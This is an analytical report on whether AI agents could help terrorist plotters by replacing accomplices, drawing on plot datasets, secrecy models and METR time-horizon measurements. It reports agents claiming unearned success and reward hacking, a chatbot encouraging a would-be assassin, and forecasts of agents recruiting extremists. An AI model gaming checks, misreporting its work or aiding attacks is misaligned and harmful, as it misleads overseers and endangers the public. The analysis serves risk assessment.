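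The mix of cases may also explain why larger groups appear more successful. The study includes 126 plots by environmental extremists, whom Jensen and colleagues classify as far-left. They found that far-left movements mostly committed property crimes or low-casualty violence, both of which succeed relatively often. If environmental extremist groups had more members than jihadist or far-right ones, their plots would raise the success rate of larger groups even if the extra members contributed little.

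START's data on jihadist plots suggest the opposite. Only 14% of the plots were by true lone actors, who had no outside direction and no face-to-face contact with supposed sympathisers, but 63% of those plots had some success. Two-thirds of all the plots involved just one person, so many people who planned to attack alone must have had contact with others, some of whom were informants.

The regression by Jensen and colleagues helps to explain this. Being a lone actor had no clear effect once they allowed for other factors. Each additional connection to other extremists raised the odds of success by 26%, but trying to recruit people for a plot lowered the odds by 82%. Plotters who already have associates are better placed than those who must look for them, because the search itself can end the plot.

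### Undercover operations

In a sting, an informant or undercover agent poses as an accomplice and gathers evidence, sometimes by supplying a fake weapon. Gruenewald and colleagues found informants in more than 64% of unsuccessful jihadist plots and undercover agents in 42%. Some of these plots might not have advanced without the informant or agent, so the count of foiled plots may include some that were never likely to become attacks.

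*Understanding the Logic* (Harris-Hogan, 2015) compared 71 jihadist plots in the United States, Britain and Australia between 2000 and mid-2012. Almost 80% of the 42 plots that began without help from an international group targeted the United States. Harris-Hogan suggests this may be because American jihadists were more scattered and had fewer links abroad, and because US undercover operations often brought plots to a conclusion earlier.

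Nobody knows how many foiled plots would have failed on their own, but a rough limit is possible. Informants were the main means of stopping about 27 of START's 121 plots. If none of those 27 had been a real threat, excluding them would lower the foiled share from 82% to 77%. The drop would be larger if many of the cases that START attributes to surveillance also depended on undercover work.

Stings distort bomb statistics too. Gruenewald and colleagues report that 67% of unsuccessful plots involved bombs, compared with 8% of killings. The gap partly reflects how hard bombs are to make. But in START's data, 12 of the 61 plots that the authorities discovered at the talking stage still reached the final stage, and most of those 12 involved undercover officers who had provided inert weapons. A plot that fails because an officer supplied an inert bomb is not evidence that bombs are hard to make.

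The same 12 cases nonetheless show that some people would go through with an attack if someone else did the practical work. An undercover officer supplies much of what a disorganised plotter lacks, including equipment, advice and a reason to keep going. With that help, several people pressed a button they believed would set off a bomb. Stings can't show how common such people are, because officers choose whom to approach and may encourage them as well as help them.

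Gruenewald and colleagues describe one case that is difficult to classify. Nicholas Teausant, a 20-year-old student who had befriended an FBI informant online, was suspected of planning to bomb the Los Angeles subway. He called off the plan himself, but he did so because he was frightened by the arrest of an unrelated suspect who had also befriended an informant. Police later arrested Teausant on his way to Syria. He also claimed not to remember the subway plan.

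### Plots that leave no record

Jensen and colleagues included a plot only if someone involved had been arrested, charged or convicted over it and there was evidence of at least one practical step, such as trying to get a weapon. Their dataset would therefore miss a person who spent a month comparing prices, got discouraged and told nobody. Dahl found only nine plots that the plotters themselves had called off, and he remarks that the public rarely learns of such cases.

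Petter Nesser, who studies terrorism at the Norwegian defence research institute FFI, argued in a talk at the University of Oslo that completed attacks are only what remains after security services have foiled other plots. Analysts who count only attacks can therefore misjudge the threat. Counting foiled plots as well corrects part of that bias, but it still leaves out plots that neither the police nor the public ever noticed. Analysts also have to decide when a plot begins, because people use "plot" for anything from a vague intention to concrete preparation, as Nesser notes in an article for the University of Oslo.

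Even a modest number of undetected plots would greatly raise the share that failed or was abandoned. If, for every plot in the data from Jensen and colleagues, one other group took a first step and then quietly gave up, that share would rise from about 8% to 54%. Nobody knows the true ratio, and the 54% would include people who simply changed their minds. Dahl cites the terrorism expert Brian Jenkins, who says that interrogations often reveal far more plots than officials knew about, but that some of these plots are fantasy.

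One group in the data resembles these missing cases. Jensen and colleagues identified 132 people who were charged over threats but had not chosen a specific target or taken any appreciable step towards an attack. Some may never have meant their threats, and others may not have known where to start. An AI agent could make a difference only to those who didn't know where to start, and the two groups are seldom distinguishable from court records.

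The unseen plots also make it harder to use plot outcomes to detect the effect of AI agents. In the data from Jensen and colleagues, about 86% of known unsuccessful plots were foiled rather than failed, even though the plotters had no help from AI agents. A high foiled share in future would therefore not show that agents had removed the practical barriers. Researchers would have to look for a change from this baseline and for a rise in the number of elaborate plots that reach the final stage.

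### What better organisation could change

Some causes of failure are clerical, such as missed dates, tasks done in the wrong order, forgotten requirements and plans that stall because nobody follows them up. An agent could in principle help with all of these. It could also keep a plotter from giving up because they were tired of the paperwork, but it could not do the same for a plotter who no longer wanted to kill.

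Other causes of failure lie outside the plan. An AI agent's help with organisation would not stop a shop assistant from calling the police or turn an informant into a real accomplice. It might reduce the need for accomplices, but it might also leave new traces for investigators, so it could raise or lower the number of foiled plots. Faulty weapons are mostly a technical problem, and avoiding them can depend on tacit knowledge.

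Obtaining a weapon is partly clerical work, such as keeping a list of sellers, but it can also require persuading a wary seller. In the regression by Jensen and colleagues, plotters who obtained a weapon had nearly ten times the odds of success of those who didn't. Some of that difference follows by definition, since nobody can use a weapon they don't have, and police often intervene before a plotter gets one. About 86% of the records in that analysis involved someone who had obtained a weapon, so failure to get one stopped a minority of known plots.

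If better organisation had prevented every recorded failure in the known plots, and the police had caught none of the extra attackers, the share of plots in which someone used a weapon would have risen from about 43% to 51%. For mass-casualty plots, it would have risen from 28% to 36%. The real gain would be smaller, because many of those failures were technical rather than organisational. The estimate does not cover people who gave up without being detected, for whom the effect could be larger.

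It also assumes that plotters would keep attempting the same kinds of attack. Jensen and colleagues found that most perpetrators of recent mass-casualty crimes did little more than choose a target and get a weapon, usually a gun. Such plots would give an agent little to organise. Better organisation would matter more for the elaborate schemes that most plotters now avoid, especially those that one person cannot carry out alone.

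## Can an AI agent take the place of accomplices?

An elaborate attack can need more work than one person can do. Accomplices share the work, but they also talk, quarrel and change their minds, and any of them could lead the police to the others. An AI agent that could do an accomplice's job would give a plotter the labour without those risks. Whether it could do so depends on what accomplices contribute to a plot and how they endanger it.

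### Why terrorist groups keep paperwork

In the late 1990s al-Qaeda's military commander, Abu Hafs al-Masri, wrote to an explosives expert about travel expenses. The expert had taken 75,000 rupees for a family trip to Egypt, booked tickets for 40,000 and kept the rest, without giving the accountant a voucher. Shapiro and Siegel quote the letter in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (2012) and try to explain why a secret organisation would put such matters in writing.

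Jacob Shapiro, a political scientist at Princeton University, develops the explanation in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013). Members of a terrorist group often disagree with their leaders about whom to attack, how much violence to use and how to spend money, and some are less competent than others. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, where the "agent" is a person acting for someone else. Leaders can control such people only by giving orders, demanding reports and keeping records. All of these can expose the group, so leaders who want more control have to give up some secrecy.

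Shapiro and Siegel give three reasons leaders need a record of what members have done. Luck affects every operation, so one failure doesn't show whether an operative was lazy or unlucky. Few people are willing to join, so leaders often have to discipline a bad member instead of finding a new one. And when a leader dies or goes to prison, the successor knows only what somebody wrote down or remembers.

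Groups need some messages simply to coordinate. *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists* (Shapiro, 2013) recounts that Gerry Bradley, a former member of the Provisional IRA, required daily reports from subordinates in Belfast in 1973 so that different units' operations would not conflict.

To see how common these problems are, Shapiro and Siegel read 90 memoirs by people from 32 terrorist groups since 1880. Fifty-seven described significant conflicts between leaders and members, and 25 described record-keeping that could have helped the authorities. The book extends the sample to 108 memoirs from 40 groups, according to a review by Marone (2014). Memoir writers are not typical members, but Shapiro and Siegel expect them to play down quarrels and leave out dull paperwork, which would make both look rarer than they were. A more serious limitation is that the memoirs describe organisations,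 many of them long-lived, so they are weaker evidence about three friends planning a single attack.

Shapiro and Siegel also studied 109 internal papers of al-Qaeda in Iraq's successor organisation, which coalition forces captured near Sinjar in October 2007. The papers include 44 signed pledges by fighters and 43 reports on staff, equipment and money. Anyone who received funds had to sign for them and sign again to show how they had spent them. An early financial report covered two months in broad categories, while a later one covered 15 days and listed every payment. The leaders knew that keeping information was a security risk and warned local commanders about it in one memo. The papers are not a random sample, and Shapiro and Siegel suspect that the translators made some of them sound more bureaucratic.

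The trade-off between control and secrecy can change. Between 1976 and 1979 the Provisional IRA reorganised and became more secure and efficient without losing much control. Shapiro attributes this partly to "new organizational technology" and considers such innovations rare. Marone asks what exactly the term means, and whether the trade-off is less rigid than Shapiro claims. Software that let one person do the office work of a small organisation might be another example.

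### What each extra person costs

Suppose that each of *n* members has the same chance *q* of exposing a plot, and that these risks are independent. The plot then stays secret with probability

*S* = (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each person's chance of exposing the plot, *q*, is 0.1 (an invented figure), the chance of secrecy is 90% for one person, 59% for five and 35% for ten. If an agent replaced four members of a group of five, the chance of secrecy would rise from 59% to 90%, less any risk the agent added, for example through records held by AI companies. The agent would need about a 34% chance of exposing the plot to be as risky as the four people it replaced.

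Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, uses the same expression to estimate how long large conspiracies could stay secret. From three exposed scandals, including the Tuskegee syphilis study, Grimes estimated between 4 and 245 leaks per million people per year. Even at the higher rate, a plot with ten members would leak about once in 400 years, which is not believable for a terrorist group. The rates are so low because Grimes deliberately overestimated how many people knew each secret, in one case counting all 30,000 employees of the US National Security Agency, so they give no realistic value of *q* for a terrorist plot. Grimes concludes that conspiracies probably stay secret mainly by staying small, not by having unusually discreet members.

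Assuming independence is unrealistic because members of the same group have a lot in common. Suppose half of all groups are careful, with a 2% risk per member, and half are careless, with an 18% risk. The average is still 10%, but large groups stay secret more often than the formula predicts.

| People in the plot | Secret, if every member's risk is 10% | Secret, if half of groups are careful and half careless |
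|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 64% |
| 10 | 35% | 48% |

If conversations between members expose plots, the risk of exposure grows faster than the number of members, because five people form 10 pairs and ten people form 45. Contact between members also means that an informant who befriends one of them may meet the rest.

The formula also assigns the same risk to a brother as to a stranger, although in the US plot data failure is associated with recruiting new people and not with existing ties. An agent would therefore reduce the risk most for a plotter who would otherwise have to recruit someone new. Replacing a trusted friend would reduce it less, and the plotter would lose whatever the friend contributed.

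### Skills that people learn by doing

One reason to want an accomplice is their practical experience. Michael Kenney, who spent five months interviewing militants, police and intelligence analysts in Britain and Spain, explains in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010) why written instructions are a poor substitute for it. He distinguishes *techne*, technical knowledge that people can write down in explicit steps and that is the same everywhere, from *mētis*, a form of tacit knowledge that depends on local conditions. Education does not guarantee practical skill. The doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 were less capable bomb-makers than the petty criminals who had attacked London's transport system two years earlier.

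Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, concludes that the internet is good at spreading *techne*, or abstract technical knowledge, but not very useful for spreading the practical skills terrorists need. People have to practise to acquire those skills, which exposes them to surveillance, and an AI agent can't practise for them.

Kenney was writing about manuals and websites. Unlike these, an AI model can answer questions and help diagnose what went wrong. But its help depends on the user's description of the problem, and a novice may not notice the detail that matters. This may be one reason AI did not clearly increase the number of novices who finished the laboratory work in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

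Some of what Kenney counts as practical skill has become easier to get from text. Two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had fought in Bosnia and were originally meant to be pilots. They needed help from English-speaking residents even to rent a flat in California, and al-Qaeda replaced them as pilots with men who had lived in Germany for years. Today an AI model could provide some of that help by translating a lease and explaining what a landlord expects, but it could not give someone the hours of practice that flying takes.

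### What an agent could take over

The strongest case for replacing accomplices with an AI agent is in clerical work. According to Shapiro, members of the Red Brigades, an Italian group active in the 1970s and early 1980s, reported spending more time accounting for their activities than training or preparing attacks. An agent can draft a plan, keep accounts and track deadlines without pushing for a different target or stealing travel money. Shapiro and Siegel think the option of bargaining for immunity makes human middlemen hard to control, and an agent doesn't have that option.

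The benefit depends on whom the agent replaces. A group that replaced only its bookkeeper would still need most of its reports to supervise its fighters. A plotter who replaced everyone would have nobody to supervise, and so would no longer need expense claims or membership lists.

Someone already working alone would gain no secrecy from using an AI agent, since they have no accomplices to replace. But they might be able to attempt something larger, which matters because so many known plots involve only one person.

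An agent's loyalty can also be divided. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, an analysis of who would be legally responsible for crimes that agents organise, points out that an agent follows instructions from its developer as well as its user. If the developer has trained it to refuse criminal requests, it may stop helping the plotter halfway through. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that the law should require such refusals, especially when agents do government work. They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and would break the law for them when they expected to get away with it. They warn that there may be a market for henchmen unless the law discourages it.

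The GAO's covert test showed that refusal is an unreliable obstacle for now, but the investigators asked only for plans. A project that takes weeks gives an agent many more chances to refuse, and a plotter who has delegated most of the work may be unable to finish it alone.

Delegating to software also brings back a form of the supervision problem. An agent's user can't easily tell whether a task that looks complete really is, much as a terrorist leader can't easily tell whether an operative did the job badly or was unlucky. A novice is especially likely to miss an error such as the invented budget in the AI Village.

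A human accomplice can catch such mistakes by drawing on their own experience and by going to look in person. A second agent could check the first one's work, but two copies of the same model may well overlook the same error. The plotter would then have to be competent enough to check the work personally, which limits how far an agent can make up for the plotter's lack of competence.

### Work that still needs a person

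Many accomplices do physical work that an agent on a computer can't do, such as carrying a box, driving a car or watching a building. O'Keefe and colleagues restrict their definition of an AI agent to tasks a person could do at a computer, because progress in robotics has been much slower.

Krook argues that an agent can replace accomplices by hiring people. With payment details and an account on a freelance platform, it could give physical jobs to workers who may not know they are contributing to a crime. One platform, RentAHuman, exists for agents to hire people, and its listings have included taking photographs and attending meetings. Krook treats the platform as a prototype, notes that some users call it a scam, and cites no attack organised this way.

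Hiring strangers also brings back some of the risk the agent was supposed to remove. In Grimes's model, only people who know the secret can leak it, so a worker who suspects nothing adds no risk. But a worker who finds a job odd has no loyalty to the plotter and can ask questions, refuse the job or call the police. An unwitting stranger is also less able to replace an accomplice the more a job requires skill or knowledge of its purpose.

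Accomplices also give each other courage, and software can provide some encouragement too. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who had a mental illness, told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot praised and reassured him, and Krook reports that the judge considered this part of the reason for the crime. But Chail already had the intention before he told the chatbot, and nobody can know whether it would have faded without the chatbot's encouragement.

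Pressure from other people is harder to replace. Someone who has promised friends to be somewhere at a set time may go because they are ashamed to back out. A reminder from an agent doesn't carry the same obligation, and the user can switch it off. But a friend may talk a plotter out of an attack, so working with an agent instead could remove a restraint as well as that pressure.

### Agents that recruit people

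An agent might help to find accomplices instead of replacing them. Yeo (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Recruit* that agents could take over parts of extremist recruitment that now require a lot of personal attention. In 2015 and 2016, for example, Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian member of Islamic State, became one of its most influential recruiters in Southeast Asia by building relationships with sympathisers on Facebook and Telegram. Yeo expects that agents could identify vulnerable people, contact them under invented identities and keep many conversations going, while human recruiters concentrated on strategy.

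Yeo's warning is a forecast. Yeo says there is no evidence so far of chatbots being used in an organised way to radicalise people, and that the threat depends on whether agents can create and run social media accounts by themselves. Yeo therefore recommends banning AI agents from contacting people first, even for harmless purposes.

Even if such agents found many sympathisers, somebody would still have to decide whom to trust with a plan, and a wider search would reach more people who might report it. If each person had a 2% chance of reporting the plan, approaching 50 people would lead to at least one report 64% of the time. Recruits would also have their own aims, so their leader would again have to supervise them, which puts groups at risk. Automated recruitment would probably be more useful to a movement that wants a large following than to a small group trying to keep an attack secret.

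## How well do AI agents carry a long project through?

An AI agent can take over an accomplice's work only if it finishes the tasks it starts. The best agents now complete self-contained software tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week. They are much less reliable in everyday research at the companies that build them, where people still choose the goals and judge the results.

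### Time horizons

METR compares agents by their time horizon, the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it typically works several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it relies on estimates. Each agent then gets six independent runs at each of more than a hundred tasks. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got a passing score by cheating, and METR fits a curve to the results:

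*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* equals 0.8.

Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, and a computer can score the results. The people METR hires know as little about the background as the agent does, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours, and someone who already knew the project less. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a figure for software is weak evidence of how long a task an agent could complete when organising an event or a crime.

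### The latest measurements

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026, adding more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

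The 95% confidence intervals in METR's data for slightly older models, reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* in October 2026, show how uncertain such figures are.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 19% |
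| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10% |

The 50% horizon more than doubled between the two Claude models, while the 80% horizon rose by less than half. The intervals are wide enough that this difference could be chance, and METR reports that the two horizons have followed very similar trends over the years. The 80% column is still the better guide for anyone who wants to hand over a job and leave it alone.

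Ajeya Cotra of METR explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) why the ranges are so wide. METR had few very long tasks, and more often had to guess how long those would take a person. The best models had also solved most of the tasks, so the results did little to distinguish them. Before the November update, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The human times add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of a "working week" could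 therefore be two days or more than two weeks.

### The constant-hazard model

If an agent succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, how would it do on a 40-hour one? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has got. Survival analysts call this a constant hazard. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

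*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is again the 50% horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

An agent with a horizon of 16 hours has a 2^(−2.5), or about 18%, chance of completing a 40-hour task. Its chance of success reaches 80% only on tasks of up to about 5 hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

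Ord's model uses the same chain of stages, with each minute of work as one stage. It fitted the results of early 2025 agents about as well as METR's curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of those agents, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, or about 25% as long. The model predicts 32%, which was within the margin of error.

The newer ratios, between 10% and 19%, are further off. METR's own curve gives quite different results for the same 16-hour agent when β is set to about 0.6 to match the two horizons of Claude Opus 4.6.

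| Length of task | Success with a constant hazard | Success on METR's curve, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 84% |
| 5 hours | 81% | 67% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 37% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 20% |

The constant-hazard model overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. The last row is well outside the range of tasks that METR had tested, so it shows little beyond how far the two curves diverge. If GPT-6 Astra's working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and its curve has the same shape as Claude Opus 4.6's, its 80% horizon is only about four hours, compared with 13 hours under a constant hazard.

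Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes him as writing in 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the rate falls as a task goes on. This could happen if agents fixed some of their early mistakes, or if the start of a task were the hardest part.

Zhao shows that METR's curves can't establish that the hazard falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 4 hours on half of all tasks and 64 hours on the rest. Its average success is 45% at 16 hours and still 32% at 40 hours, even though the hazard never falls within any task, because the agent fails almost all the long, hard tasks and passes most of the long, easy ones. The figures for people are ambiguous in the same way. Ord noted that METR's human testers succeeded about half the time at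 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at around 12 hours, where a constant hazard predicts 6%. The testers may have been better at correcting mistakes, or some may have been more able than others.

### Trying again

Whether retrying a failed run helps depends on which of these explanations is right. If each run succeeds or fails by chance, an agent with an 18% chance on a 40-hour task has a 62% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. If the task is too hard for the agent, more tries will not help.

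METR's data suggest that agents fail consistently on some tasks and only sometimes on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near the limit of what OpenAI's GPT-5 can do, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success was 50% on each task in the mixed group, three tries at every task would produce at least one success on about 63% of tasks, compared with 88% if its chance had been 50% on every task. The user would also have to recognise which attempts worked.

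These results favor someone whose project is of a kind the agent handles well, since the agent will probably handle the next such project too. Zhao cites an analysis of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. That length was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, which requires only one success. It would have been four times shorter if the chance of failure per unit of time had been constant and the tasks equally hard.

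Individual steps may also get harder when they are part of a longer project. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao gave each model a short version of a task and a version with twice as many steps. Accuracy on the steps that both versions shared was lower in the longer version every time. The longer lists of information in the instructions seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. The task was artificial, but the result casts doubt on any estimate that predicts success on a long task by multiplying success rates from short ones.

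Splitting a project into short jobs might avoid this problem, but then somebody has to divide the work and combine the results. METR excludes work that splits easily from its long tasks, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault.

### Agents in ordinary work

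AI companies have begun to publish figures on the work their own staff give to agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, decide which results to pursue and choose whether to release a model.

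AI agents are far from dependable on research tasks that take a few hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November in which agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That would put their 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, at around two or three hours for this work, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, as agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

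Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that charts like METR's badly overstate what agents can do in real work. Naam estimates that METR's trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure from Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compares the same models, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times.

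Part of the remaining gap may come from Naam's method. The METR figures in the comparison are estimates based on a general index of AI capability, not direct measurements by METR. METR did measure an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, about six times the OpenAI figure. Naam also responds to the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If a fifth were, no agent could reach 80% at any length, but this would not explain why agents do so much better at some kinds of research than at others.

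Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability. METR's November update also found agents weaker on tasks where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

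All of this is expert work. Booking a hall or keeping a list of deadlines takes less expertise than AI research, so an agent's horizon might be longer for logistics than for research. The AI Village's agents, for instance, drafted plans for their 2026 event quickly. But the harder parts involved other people, and METR's tasks include very little work with other people.

### What a supervisor adds

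With an expert in charge, agents have completed much larger projects. Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved the Bun software project, about 535,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in 11 days. According to Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines. One engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work. That engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

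Both projects involved far more work than a human working week, so a time horizon does not limit what a person can achieve with agents. In both, agents also multiplied the output of people who already knew the job. A supervising engineer can decide what the new program must do, notice when an agent has misunderstood, and judge when the result is good enough to use. The old program also helps, because engineers can run both versions and compare them.

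The constant-hazard model gives a rough estimate of the benefit of good supervision. Suppose the agent with a 16-hour horizon attempts the 40-hour task, and a person checks the work after every five hours' worth. If the person notices that the agent has failed a part, the agent gets one more try at it.

| Supervision | Chance of finishing the 40-hour task |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| The person notices half of all failures | 37% |
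| The person notices every failure | 73% |

The supervised figures are probably too high because they assume that a second try is independent of the first, but the difference between them is more informative. The same agent is about twice as likely to finish for someone who recognises every mistake as for someone who misses half of them. This supports the weak claim about practical barriers more than the strong one, because agents would help novices, but experienced organisers would still be well ahead. Better agents would shrink the difference because they would make fewer mistakes.

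### How long projects go wrong

Agents on long projects sometimes lose sight of the goal, as o3 did when it neglected the AI Village's search for a venue. METR found a subtler version of this problem when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. An agent that picks the wrong measure can work for days and report steady progress without getting closer to the goal.

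Agents also report success they haven't achieved. METR searches its results for "reward hacks", in which an agent scores well without doing the task as intended. Several people review the suspicious runs before METR publishes a time horizon, but someone using an agent at home has no such reviewers.

A third difficulty is that a plan made on the first day depends on assumptions about prices, dates and other people, some of which will turn out to be wrong. The agent has to notice the problem and work out which later steps it affects. METR's tasks are clear and self-contained, so they test this skill only to a limited extent. OpenAI's results suggest that agents are better at noticing problems than at tracing their effects, since monitoring a training run was among the things they did best.

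These problems have become less crude since 2025, when the AI Village's agents searched for a mailing list that didn't exist. By June 2026, METR was criticizing Mythos 5 for occasionally misreading nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. The model also solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR could not find the limit of its ability with its 38 hardest software tasks. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate cutting-edge research projects lasting several weeks. Agents still made some simple mistakes in the AI Village's 2026 event, and the tests differ too much to show how fast each kind of failure is becoming less common.

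### Why software flatters agents

A coding agent can often find out within seconds whether its code runs. If it doesn't, the agent can read the error message, change a line and try again, and the failed attempt has almost no consequences. Agents that break into computer networks have some of the same advantages, but agents that run shops have to deal with customers and suppliers.

Quick checks also help developers train agents. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Developers have therefore improved agents most at coding and mathematics. Training is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm.

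Even within software, automatic checks make agents look better than they are. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when people graded the work as a whole than when automated tests were used. Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain or miss what the customer wanted. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

Agents should do well at the parts of a practical project that a computer can check as easily as code, such as whether two appointments clash or a budget adds up. Other steps depend on an answer from somebody else. Suppose a step has a 50% chance of working and an agent may try it three times. If each try takes a minute, the agent has an 88% chance of getting past the step within three minutes. If each try means waiting four days for a reply, the three tries take up to 12 days, and the project's deadline may pass first. Some steps allow only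 one try, because a failure uses up the money or makes the other person suspicious.

Time horizons count hours of work but not time spent waiting. Forty hours of organising might be spread over three months, and an agent would have to resume the work after each gap and notice when an expected reply had never come. An agent that can do a 40-hour programming task in one sitting may or may not be able to do this.

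## Can AI agents buy, book and deal with people?

An AI agent can remember to follow up on a late reply, but someone still has to be willing to answer. Buying goods, booking rooms and hiring help all depend on other people, and often on institutions, such as banks, that check customers' identities.

To do business, an agent needs accounts on the sites it will use, a way to pay, an identity that others can check, and a seller who accepts it as a customer. Problems with accounts alone were enough to delay the AI Village's agents in 2025. An agent also usually needs a person or company to enter contracts for it. For example, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed the lease itself when it wanted an agent to run a café in Stockholm, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

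### Tools that read and tools that act

The tools that developers publish and install give some idea of what agents do. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, all using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. The study sorted them into three types: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file, an inbox or a bank balance.

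| Kind of tool | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Half of the tools only read information, but the share of downloads that went to tools that take actions rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. These matter for procurement because an agent with a browser can use an ordinary online shop, even if the shop has built nothing for agents.

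Tools that make payments have also spread. Stein counted 47 servers (small programs that bundle one or more tools) with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. That is a 34-fold increase, but the total number of tools grew 36-fold in the same period, so payment tools seem to have spread at about the same rate as tools overall. Software development still accounted for 90% of server downloads.

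Downloads are a rough measure of use. Stein had figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A developer who installs a payment tool and tries it once counts as much as a business that pays suppliers with it every day. The data show growing demand for agents that act, but don't measure how often the actions succeed.

### A simulated vending machine

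*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tests whether an agent can run a small simulated business by ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. The better models of early 2025 made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in long loops that had little to do with the business, and they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to when a model's working memory filled up.

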